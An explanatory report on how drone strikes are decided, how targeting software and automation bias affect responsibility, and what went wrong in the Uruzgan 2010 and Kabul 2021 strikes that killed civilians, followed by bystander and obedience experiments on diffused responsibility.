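# Responsibility and reliance on machines in drone strikes

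## How a drone strike is decided and what the main terms mean

A drone strike is a missile or bomb attack from an aircraft with nobody on board. In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) defines an armed drone narrowly, as a reusable aircraft with no human operator aboard, at least one weapon, and the sensors and communication links to direct that weapon. This excludes one-way "kamikaze" drones, which crash into their targets. From late 2001 until 2015, only the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom used armed drones in this sense. Pakistan, Nigeria, Iran and Turkey had joined them by the end of 2016, and fourteen states had carried out strikes by the time Enemark wrote.

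The American MQ-9 Reaper is a typical large drone. It is 36 feet long and carries up to eight Hellfire missiles or a mix of larger bombs. Its crew can fly it by satellite from another continent, but signals may take several seconds to arrive, so a second crew near the runway handles take-off and landing.

The crew is a small part of the organisation behind a strike. Intelligence staff, video analysts, lawyers and commanders all contribute, often from different bases, and software now does some of the work they used to do. This raises worries that responsibility for a death becomes hard to feel and to assign, and that those involved may trust the software too much. Whether such trust leads to excessive killing or to other kinds of mistakes is a question of fact, but the evidence is easy to misread without knowing the procedure and defining a few terms carefully.

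### From first sighting to damage assessment

American officers call the sequence of steps in a strike the kill chain. The six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, sets them out for "dynamic" targeting, which covers targets identified too late for the day's plan. Deliberate targeting, for planned targets, is the same in substance but allows more time. *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint doctrine of the U.S. armed services, adds the inputs and expected outputs of each step. Both documents describe how a strike should go. Real strikes are messier, and the CIA and other countries' forces have their own procedures.

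In an invented case, a Reaper is circling over a rural road when a pickup truck stops at a house that intelligence staff have linked to a bomb-maker, and two men load something long into the back. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when required. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the truck. Analysts elsewhere study the same video through a network that turns data from the Reaper and other aircraft into intelligence, described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* fact sheet. So far the truck is only an "emerging target", something that merits a closer look. Staff can pursue it, pass it to the slower planning process, keep watching, discard it, or enter it on the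 no-strike list.

Fixing the target requires a location exact enough for a weapon and a positive identification, which is a judgement, based on observed characteristics, that the thing on the screen is what it is believed to be. Nearly every later step depends on that judgement, and the analysts who inform it may see only part of the evidence. Lt. Col. Paul Stump of Air Combat Command described the older way of working as a line of people who each had one narrow job. An analyst in that system could have the answer in a publicly available source and still be assigned to report on the Reaper's data.

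If the crew loses the truck under trees while tracking it, staff will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find, because the truck that comes out on the other side may be a different one.

The target step is often the longest. Staff in an air operations centre check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when a force may fire) and the no-strike list. They choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). A military lawyer, or judge advocate, advises, but under the doctrine commanders and operators make the final decision. Which commander decides depends on the target. The joint force commander can delegate the authority to engage to the air component commander, who can delegate it again to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. Certain sensitive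 targets need approval from above the joint force commander. In other cases the authority can pass down to the aircrew, who must meet set criteria before they release a weapon.

Someone then orders the engagement, and the crew has to receive the order, understand it and carry it out. Checks on identity continue during the attack, so a child who comes into view late should still affect the decision. The first assessment afterwards, often made with the camera that found the truck, looks at whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did. It is a poor way to learn who was in the truck, and under *JP 3-60* it does not normally justify a second attack unless a miss is confirmed.

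An armed drone can shorten this process. When the aircraft that spots a target can also attack it, the find and fix steps may happen almost together, and the target and engage steps may go ahead without lengthy approval. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, planners with less time may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, which can raise the risk of collateral damage.

### Where software enters

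Targeting staff already use programs that estimate what a munition will do to a structure, or where a toxic plume would drift after a strike on a chemical site. They also follow a standard five-step method for estimating collateral damage. These tools are used once a possible target has been identified. Newer software is used earlier, to help determine who or what is a target.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates the difference with a fictional strike, assembled from functions that, according to the organisation, advanced militaries already use. Algorithms flag unusual truck traffic in satellite images of a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which a program translates as "launching soon"; the duty translator is unavailable. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and, from his calls, social media contacts and movements, scores his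 likely membership of the enemy force at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. A drone takes off only after this, so the identification is partly made before anyone watches live video. The drone's own vision software then labels the figures at the site as military-aged males. The story is not evidence of how often anything like this happens, but it shows data fusion, the joining of separate sources into one picture, and how one program's estimate becomes the next program's input.

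According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, the American Maven Smart System identifies objects, assigns confidence scores to potential targets, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a human gives the final go-ahead. That makes it a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can identify, track and attack a target without further human intervention.

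*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sets out the usual terms for how much control a human has over an attack. A human "in the loop" must authorise the use of force. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that can fire by itself, and may have a few seconds to veto it. When the human is "off the loop", nobody oversees the attack. An ordinary Reaper strike has a human in the loop, even if software picked out the target. The paper also cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target, to attack without human approval in the final stage.

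These categories specify who takes the last step, but not how much thought that person gives it. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that AI now reaches the verdict itself, whereas earlier technologies only informed a human decision. That overstates AI's formal authority, since a person still approves the strike, but it may be about right for an analyst with three minutes and a score of seven. Bode similarly argues that a human in the loop can be ornamental. The 2023 American directive on autonomy in weapons requires appropriate human judgement, but that phrase sets no minimum time for review. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this weakness at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

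### Three questions about one death

Suppose the missile hits the truck and the men inside were farmers. Asking who was responsible means asking three separate questions.

The crew caused the deaths, and so did the commander who approved the strike, the analyst who reported a weapon, and perhaps an engineer who set a threshold in a scoring program two years earlier. They may not all feel responsible. A sensor operator who watched the men for six hours may feel responsible for the rest of her life, although she acted on other people's judgement, while the engineer may never hear of the deaths. Whether a court, a superior or the public can hold any of them to account depends on rules and on what each person knew, and the standard in criminal law is especially high.

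The answers to these questions can differ. Bode uses the term "moral crumple zone", coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, for the human operator who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. A responsibility gap is the opposite case, a harm for which, some philosophers argue, nobody can fairly answer because a machine shaped the outcome. In some experiments, people feel less responsible when others share an act, but this does not show that anyone was less of a cause or deserves less blame.

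### Errors of groups and errors with machines

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less responsible when others share in an act or could also act. In the truck case, an analyst who doubts that the long object is a weapon keeps quiet, because the pilot, the lawyer and the commander are all watching the same video.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding any one person who is responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. It differs from diffusion of responsibility, which is about how responsible people feel rather than who is to blame. Investigators of the truck strike might find a vague tip, a hasty translation and an approval that relied on both, none of which would have killed anyone on its own. Under Air Force doctrine, the air commander's staff, subordinate commands and aircrews share responsibility for complying with the rules of engagement.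 This is sensible because several people can then stop a bad strike, but it also creates the conditions for both problems.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other information. For example, the crew might accept the software's label of "rocket launcher" without zooming in on what is actually an irrigation pipe. Bode describes the bias more loosely, as trusting the machine's output more than one's own critical thinking. That description would also cover following a program that really does identify vehicles better than a tired analyst, which is sensible and will save lives.

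The bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them, as when the software draws no box around a child beside the truck and nobody checks whether anyone is there. In a commission error, people act on a machine's wrong advice, as when the crew fires because the software mislabelled the pipe.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been more accurate. A commander who saw the software mistake a tractor for a launcher last week might dismiss its correct warning that this truck belongs to a clinic, and approve the strike.

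So deference to software does not inherently favour killing. If the software wrongly clears a truck full of fighters, a deferential crew will let them drive off. Deference will lead to too many deaths where the software flags too many people, or where staff consult it for reasons to strike and seldom for reasons to hold fire. Analysts can also misread a screen without deferring to a machine, as when someone who expects a bomb-maker mistakenly sees one in grainy video. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), a study of American and Israeli military investigations, treats automation bias separately from confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one already expects.

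### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The law of war places three duties on the people who plan and carry out an attack. One of these, distinction, requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may target civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as bombing a residential area because enemy forces might be in it.

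Precautions are the care that people take before an attack. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, call off an attack if the target proves to be civilian or the expected harm excessive, and give warning where circumstances permit. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

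Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The Air Force gives the example of a power grid that serves both an enemy airbase and a city. Commanders must weigh the effects on the city's people against the concrete military gain, and they have no formula for doing so.

Killing a misidentified civilian and accepting too many bystander deaths are therefore different wrongs. On 16 July 2014 Israeli forces in Gaza attacked several figures whom drone operators had identified as Hamas operatives. All were young children, and four died and four were injured. As Krebs recounts, an Israeli military investigation attributed the error to misinterpretation of the drone video. Because the targets were misidentified, the legal argument is about whether the people involved did enough to verify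 what they saw. Suppose instead that the man in the pickup really is the bomb-maker, but the commander strikes while the pickup is parked in a crowded market. Any wrong would then lie in how many other people the commander was prepared to kill along with him, and better recognition software would not change that.

One of these wrongs can also hide the other, because a collateral damage estimate counts only the people near a target whom analysts have identified as civilians. If analysts mistake a civilian for a fighter, the estimate leaves that person out, and killing them counts as a military advantage. For example, when five farmers in a truck on an empty road are misidentified as fighters, the expected civilian toll is zero, and staff can carry out the proportionality check correctly without catching the mistake.

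## Two drone strikes decided by people: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

In Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, and again in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces watched civilians by drone for hours, mistook them for fighters and killed them. People chose the target each time, and nothing in the public record suggests that a program recommended it. The mistakes didn't come from deference to a targeting algorithm, so the two strikes are a useful baseline for judging newer systems.

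The Uruzgan strike is much better documented than the Kabul one. Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale of the US Army led the main investigation and produced a file of about 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the military's transcript of the radio traffic and cockpit talk in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, after their newspaper obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, used the transcript to study how the people involved built a case for a lawful strike. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the morning from McHale's file in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Holder and Gregory are both critical of the strike, but they quote at length and mostly agree on what people said.

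### Who was watching the convoy

An American special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod at three in the morning to look for a Taliban bomb factory. The troops picked up Taliban radio calls to gather for an attack. The crew of an AC-130 gunship, a large armed aircraft, spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village.

The people in them were civilians. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, they came from a cluster of poor villages in neighbouring Daikundi province. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark because they thought it was safer.

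The ground force commander, an Army captain in Khod, had the authority to order an attack. A joint terminal attack controller beside him directed aircraft by radio from the ground. The controller spoke to a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada who were flying a Predator, an older and smaller drone than the Reaper. The crew had a mission coordinator as well as the usual pilot and sensor operator.

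The analysts who studied the Predator's video, known as screeners, were at Hurlburt Field in Florida. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that a civilian contractor oversaw them, which surprised McHale when he interviewed her. The screeners could type messages to the mission coordinator in Nevada and to a special forces command post at Kandahar, but they had no direct line to the controller. The captain would normally hear what they saw only if the Predator pilot repeated it over the radio.

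### How the reports changed on the way

The controller had made up his mind by 04:55, before the Predator arrived. He told the gunship's crew that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to engage. The rules of engagement allowed troops to strike first against "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Under a definition the United States adopted in 2005, "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate.

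The controller first wanted the gunship to fire between the vehicles and the village to hold the vehicles back. When the gunship's crew suggested that the Predator take a closer look, he put the plan to fire on hold and said he would really like to take out the trucks. So he had the drone crew look for weapons, a narrower task than finding out who was in the trucks.

Within minutes of arriving, the pilot reported "definite tactical movement". Around 05:30 the sensor operator remarked on odd cold spots on the passengers' chests, and the pilot said that men in the area wrapped weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. After that, failing to see a gun no longer counted in the passengers' favour. Over the morning the crew reported three rifles, and the screeners backed up those reports. The convoy carried no weapons, so both the crew and the screeners were wrong on this point.

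The screeners were right that there were children. At 05:36 they reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator didn't believe that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not a rifle, and then told the controller that there were two "possible" children. An intelligence sergeant later read the screeners' messages into McHale's record. None of them contained the word "possible", although the sergeant insisted that every call before the attack had been a "possible".

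At 07:38 the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator, without consulting the screeners, suggested they were about twelve, and the pilot passed this on as "early teens". The screeners agreed to "adolescents" and then reduced the count to one. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder observes that the words people used changed in those two minutes while the situation on the ground stayed the same.

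The pilot also added claims of his own. At 05:40 the screeners typed that a man had helped a child into one of the vehicles. A minute later the pilot, who thought he had seen a scuffle, radioed that the men might be using human shields. It is impossible to tell whether he and the screeners were describing the same moment.

The reports about intent mattered most. Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets flew over and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The controller assumed that the passengers were fighters and wondered whether they were "flanking" (circling round to attack from another side) or avoiding contact. The pilot said he couldn't tell.

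The lead screener, in Florida, had been plotting the convoy's route on a map. She typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area. After they had passed every road back, she typed that they were too far to be flanking. The mission coordinator replied that the jets had spooked the convoy. According to Geographical Imaginations, her assessment never reached the controller. The pilot told McHale's team that treating the convoy as a flanking force had been the "most conservative" choice, because it kept American troops safe. One of his questioners, a former brigade commander, had always understood "conservative" to mean not firing.

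People also exaggerated the danger to the troops as they passed the request for aircraft along. By 05:41 the captain had requested aircraft as a precaution, using an informal label for troops who expect contact with the enemy. By the time the request reached two Kiowa helicopter crews at another base, it said the troops were already in a fight. The crews' lieutenant took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in on a team he knew well.

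### The officers who had doubts

The night-shift officer at Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks and had received little training. He watched the video and acknowledged the captain's reports but did not wake anyone. The officer who relieved him at 07:35 saw that the convoy was moving away from Khod and fetched the command post's lawyer, Capt. Brad Cowan.

Cowan asked for the distance between the convoy and the troops, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that he could see no hostile act or hostile intent in the video. He reasoned that if the screeners could recognise someone as a child in such a poor picture, the child must be quite young. He suggested a show of force instead of an airstrike.

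Col. Gus Benton commanded the next headquarters up, at Bagram. At 08:20, just after his deputy had argued for waiting, he phoned Lt. Col. Petit, the commander at Kandahar, and pressed for a strike because he thought the convoy was about to reach Khod. Benton had not looked at a map, and he had missed an icon on the video that showed the direction of travel.

Petit heard Cowan out and did not pass on Benton's wish as an order. He accepted another unit's offer of Apache helicopters and agreed to have them stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. If this had gone ahead, the passengers would probably have lived. But nobody told the captain in Khod about the plan. His satellite link used up batteries fast, and Kandahar usually reached him by typing a message to the Predator crew, who radioed the controller, who asked the captain to switch on a phone.

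The captain had meanwhile received new intercepts about fighters gathering. His outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of a coming attack. He decided the enemy was surrounding him. He later said he had told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to clear the Kiowas to attack. The day officer at Kandahar said he would have stopped the attack. McHale could not settle the matter, because the transcripts of the captain's reports end at 06:50.

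At 08:46 the two Kiowas destroyed the vehicles with missiles and rockets. The Predator did not fire, but the order to attack was based on its crew's inaccurate reports and commanders' flawed analysis, according to a CTV News report citing a summary of McHale's investigation. The helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*.

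McHale's team counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured. Stars and Stripes reported that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report likely civilian deaths, although the drone video showed women and children at the scene.

From the interviews and the transcript it is possible to work out who knew what:

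| Who | Information that counted against a strike | Why it did not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners in Florida | Children were in the group, and the convoy was too far away to be flanking | They could not speak to the controller. The pilot softened their first report and never passed on the second |
| Predator crew in Nevada | Everything the screeners typed, and no sign of heavy weapons | They doubted the reports of children and assumed that the passengers were hiding their weapons |
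| Controller and captain in Khod | One or two possible children, and a convoy heading west | They thought a young teenager could be a fighter and took the turn west for flanking |
| Night officer at Kandahar | The live video and the reports of children | He was inexperienced and saw no reason to step in or wake anyone |
| Day officer, Cowan and Petit at Kandahar | A convoy moving away, with no hostile intent that Cowan could see | They believed they had time, planned to stop the vehicles and did not tell the captain |
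| Benton at Bagram | The direction of travel on his screen, and his deputy's advice to wait | He did not check the first and dismissed the second |
| Kiowa crews | A convoy that they thought was hours from Khod | They had no access to the drone video and believed that troops were already under attack |

McHale blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew, and command posts that failed to give the captain evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. He credited the captain with patience but found that he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. According to Holder, McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but thought the strike went against the intention of a 2009 directive on reducing civilian harm.

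Gen. Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. These penalties were administrative, not criminal. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew. The US Air Force (2010) called the deaths "deeply regrettable" and acknowledged that McHale had found problems in how both air and ground units shared information and made decisions.

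### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

The Kabul strike came in the last days of the American withdrawal, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport. US forces had received intelligence that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, at a particular place near the airport. Zemari Ahmadi, an Afghan who worked for an American aid group, was driving a white Corolla.

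Drones followed Ahmadi for about eight hours. The legal scholar Shiri Krebs describes the case in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*. Once the observers had connected Ahmadi's car with the intelligence, they interpreted everything he did afterwards as support for it. He made stops around the city, drove colleagues and loaded containers into the car. The observers thought the containers held explosives, but New York Times reporters who retraced his day concluded that the containers held water.

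Ahmadi drove home in the late afternoon, and the drone crew fired a missile at the car in the courtyard. The missile killed him, three of his children and six other relatives and neighbours. Seven of the ten dead were children.

The military at first called the Kabul strike a "righteous strike" that had prevented an imminent attack on the airport. After a newspaper investigation, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the decision and announced in November 2021 that the targeted car had posed no danger and that all the dead were civilians. He attributed the mistake to "execution errors" and confirmation bias, and found no violation of law. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior commanders, neither of whom had recommended punishing anyone.

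No transcript of this strike is public, so it is only partly known who had which contrary information. The observers had a full day of video in which Ahmadi's stops also made sense as a working day, but they had started from the tip about the car. Said told reporters that the video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking. The people deciding on the strike did not notice the child. Ahmadi's colleagues could have explained his route, but they had no part in the military's discussion.

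### What drone video leaves to the imagination

According to Krebs, drone video leaves gaps because the camera has a limited field of view and resolution, and cannot show colour in infrared. Viewers fill these gaps with what they expect to see, but still feel they have seen the result for themselves.

In January 2009 Israeli forces fired on the Al-Samouni family's house, south of Gaza City, and killed 21 civilians because people viewing a drone image thought five men holding firewood had rockets. In October 2015 an American AC-130 crew attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators attributed the error partly to the crew's reliance on infrared, which could not show the red of the hospital's emblem.

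Availability bias and anchoring make this worse. Availability bias leads people to overrate whatever comes to mind easily, so someone who has often seen insurgents in a valley will tend to see them there again. Anchoring means starting from an initial estimate and adjusting it too little. The observers seem to have anchored on the white Corolla, since they kept suspecting it after hours of ordinary driving.

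Krebs also cites early evidence that live imagery can reduce people's awareness of a situation because they trust the picture too much, which is close to automation bias. In Uruzgan, though, the crew made the judgment themselves and argued with the human screeners. The camera provided only images, so there was no machine judgment for the crew to believe. Software that was better at detecting children would not necessarily have helped, since the screeners had already detected them.

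### Four explanations compared

If diffusion of responsibility caused the Uruzgan strike, some people should have had doubts but kept quiet because others were also watching. The night officer at Kandahar, who told McHale that he "just monitored and saw what happened", comes closest to this. The Predator pilot also said during the pursuit that he was not much worried about civilian casualties from his crew's standpoint, since that judgement belonged to the captain. But the night officer was also badly prepared for his job, and the pilot was describing the division of duties more or less correctly.

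The people with the clearest doubts spoke up, so diffusion of responsibility probably played a small part at most. The screeners objected twice in writing, and Cowan told Petit in person that the grounds for a strike were insufficient. The problem of many hands is easier to see, because no one person combined the screeners' understanding of the route, Cowan's understanding of the rules and the captain's authority.

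Confirmation bias explains the Predator crew's behaviour better. When the men stopped to pray at dawn, a crew member said that this was what the Taliban do. When the convoy drove away from the troops, the crew thought it was flanking them. McHale's team asked the controller whether the passengers could have done anything to avoid the attack. He answered that they could have "travelled north", and by then almost nothing else they did would have counted in their favour.

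It is hard to separate what the crew expected to see from what they wanted to see. The sensor operator called the convoy a "sweet" target, and when the vehicles struggled to cross a river, the pilot said he hoped the water would flood them and leave the passengers waiting to be shot. One of the Florida analysts told McHale that the crew's wish to engage interfered with their assessments.

Holder has a different explanation. Troops who must identify weapons, adult men and threatening movement before they may fire will search for those three things, and they have little reason to ask whether the people on the screen are fighters at all. This explanation doesn't depend on a flaw in anyone's thinking, and Holder does not claim that the crew knew they were looking at civilians. I think he goes slightly too far in writing that nobody in the transcript refers to the law of war, since Geographical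 Imaginations quotes the sensor operator on the captain's need to assess "proportionality and distinction". But the sensor operator's remark fits Holder's account fairly well, because the crew then left that assessment to the captain and went back to looking for guns.

Time pressure is a weak explanation for Uruzgan, where the Predator crew watched the convoy for more than three and a half hours. The captain felt rushed, but largely because he had the wrong idea of where the convoy was going. He believed the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while an officer at Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes and one of the Kiowa pilots about three hours. In Kabul the pressure was more real, since the airport had just been bombed and troops there expected another attack. Even so, eight hours was enough time to assign somebody to argue that the driver was harmless.

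The remaining explanation, poor communication, directly accounts for the last failure in Uruzgan. Petit and his staff had a plan that did not involve killing anyone, but they did not tell the officer who was about to order the attack. This looks like the result of a badly run command post, and I see no sign of bias in it.

Between Florida and Khod, by contrast, the pilot passed on reports of rifles at once, but he added "possible" to reports of children and left out the warning that the convoy was too far away to be flanking. If messages had been getting lost by chance, some of the incriminating ones should have disappeared too. The most likely explanation for the Uruzgan strike is that the crew had already decided what they were looking at and controlled most of what the captain heard, while the headquarters that could have corrected them was slow and hard to reach.

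Said's finding of confirmation bias in Kabul is plausible, but outsiders can't test it against the alternatives in the same way. Witnesses' own explanations also need some care. For example, the gunship's commander told McHale that he had been reluctant to strike, but the transcript doesn't support this. Both cases are known in such detail because they went wrong, so we can't learn from them how often a crew had the same suspicions, noticed a child and held fire.

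In both strikes, US forces mistook civilians for combatants. The Predator pilot's idea of a conservative choice may help explain why they erred in that direction. He treated a mistake that could kill Americans as much worse than one that could kill strangers. People who weigh errors this way will kill too many civilians even if they read the video as well as anyone could.

### The "honest mistake" dispute

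The Pentagon's investigation called the Kabul strike an "honest mistake", which suggests that the people involved took reasonable care and that blaming them would be unfair. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale reject this view of nearly all civilian deaths from American drone strikes.

They argue that the phrase directs attention to what each individual knew. A drone strike is the work of many people, and most of them know only what their own job requires. Often none of them will have known that civilians would die. If ignorance excuses each person, nobody is to blame, however badly the organisation distributed information.

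Talbert and Wolfendale reply that ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who hits a pedestrian because he never bothered to look didn't know she was there, but we still blame him because his ignorance came from a lack of concern. Their test is whether the victim could reasonably see disregard for his or her welfare in what the person did. In their example, a torturer's victim is right to blame him even though the torturer honestly believes that torture is permissible.

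They also deny that such deaths are simply an unavoidable part of war. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whom they cite, found that civilian deaths rose and fell when the United States changed its rules of engagement or procedures. If so, commanders had some control over the number of deaths and chose how much risk civilians should bear.

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that no military works as hard to avoid civilian casualties. Capt. Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, said that mistakes happen even with the best technology, because information is incomplete or people misread it. He said the military investigates each credible case and tries to learn from it.

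The law of war also gives it some support, because commanders must take feasible care but need not be right every time. If they have met their duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality, a mistaken killing is not automatically a violation. Whether a senior officer can be liable for subordinates' mistakes is a separate question of command responsibility.

Krebs, who is otherwise a critic, also defends leniency. She favours holding organisations, more than individuals, to account for failures involving technology, because people who fear punishment will hide their errors. This is a reasonable argument against singling out a junior analyst for punishment, but it does not help the Pentagon much in the Kabul case unless the organisation faces some penalty instead.

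In Uruzgan, Talbert and Wolfendale's test gives different results for the captain and the pilot. The captain waited for hours and acted on a false impression that others had given him, so his mistake looks fairly honest, although he too could have asked harder questions. The pilot had the screeners' warnings, resented them and left one out. His stated reason, protecting the troops, was probably sincere, but the passengers' families could still reasonably see disregard in what he did. For Kabul, there is too little public evidence of what the observers said to each other to make that judgement.

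It is hard to say with confidence that the military learned from the Uruzgan strike. Afterward, McHale recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, and he also ordered changes to training. The Army's later guidance warned that words such as "flanking" can create unfounded assumptions about intent. Yet in 2013 the journalist Nick Turse found that "military-age male" was still in use, and in 2021 the observers in Kabul spent a day fitting a civilian's movements to what they already believed. Two strikes cannot establish a rate of error, however, and better training may have prevented other mistaken strikes.

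In 2022 the Pentagon issued a plan to reduce civilian harm, which led to teams dedicated to that work. Krebs notes that the plan instructed military departments and intelligence organisations to review how they train imagery analysts, as part of an effort to counter cognitive bias. The Pentagon thereby admitted that the bias is predictable, which makes "confirmation bias" a weaker excuse for future mistakes. If commanders know that analysts tend to see what they expect, the feasible care that the law requires may well include assigning someone to challenge the analysts' conclusions.

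Krebs proposes this kind of review in her Lieber Institute essay. She also wants disagreements about drone video to be visible to the people who decide on strikes. In Uruzgan, that would have meant telling the captain that the lead screener thought the convoy was leaving. The screener had typed this at about 07:10, more than an hour and a half before the helicopters fired.

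## Experiments on how shared action weakens felt responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility probably played only a small part in the Uruzgan strike, but a transcript doesn't reliably show what people felt. In a laboratory, psychologists can compare people who share an act with people who do the same thing alone. Since the 1960s they have studied bystanders and people who follow or relay orders, and more recently people who work alongside a machine. Some experiments measure feelings and others behaviour, and either can change without the other.

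### Bystanders to a seizure

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, staged a medical emergency for students at New York University. They wanted to explain why, according to newspapers, 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without calling the police. Those reports later turned out to be badly exaggerated, but the experiment doesn't depend on them.

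Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing. One of the supposed students mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. An assistant was sitting at the end of the hall, and the experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room.

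Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the victim's microphone cut out. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were. The average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds. Everyone who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, but more than a third of those in the largest group never did. These figures come from 52 women. A small group of men responded about as fast as women in the same situation.

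Darley and Latané gave three reasons why a listener might not help: the listeners share the duty to help, they share the blame if no help comes, and one of them may already have gone for help. The last reason has little to do with feeling less responsible, since even a very conscientious student could have stayed put for that reason.

The experiment measured behaviour, from which Darley and Latané inferred the drop in felt responsibility. Their questionnaire gives the inference little support. Students who thought others were listening said this had not affected what they did, and students remembered having much the same thoughts whatever the size of the group. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent.

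The victim's chance of getting help fell much less than each listener's chance of giving it. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of going for help, and they act independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. But help came more slowly: after 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance. So adding people to a strike's chain of review may still protect civilians, provided there is time and each reviewer can stop the process, which the screeners in Florida could not do even though they objected early enough.

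Failing to help is also different from taking part in harm. Darley and Latané believed that the students who stayed in their rooms had never decided to do nothing and were still torn. Such indecision leaves someone having a seizure without help, but a pilot who is torn about whether to fire keeps the people on the ground alive for the time being. A strike also requires people to act, often on orders, whereas the students only had to stay in their chairs. The seizure experiment is a closer match for someone like the night officer at Kandahar, who could have stepped in and didn't. Unlike the students, though, he could have asked his colleagues what they thought, and Darley and Latané suspected that such communication might counteract the effect.

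### Giving orders and passing them on

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run at Yale University in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest voltage. In one variation, the participant only did supporting tasks while a second person, who secretly worked for Milgram, pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the end.

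Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann separated the roles more clearly in a 1974 experiment with students in Sydney. The "transmitters" relayed the experimenter's orders, and the "executants" gave the shocks. Fifty-four percent of the transmitters obeyed to the end, compared with 28 percent of the executants.

Both results concern the behaviour of civilians, and lower felt responsibility is only one possible explanation. Milgram's assistants may have thought that the shocks would continue whatever they did. A person who relays an order is also one step further from the victim, and distance itself affects obedience. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, a study of brain activity during a virtual shooting task, cites Milgram's finding that participants obeyed less when they were physically closer to the victim.

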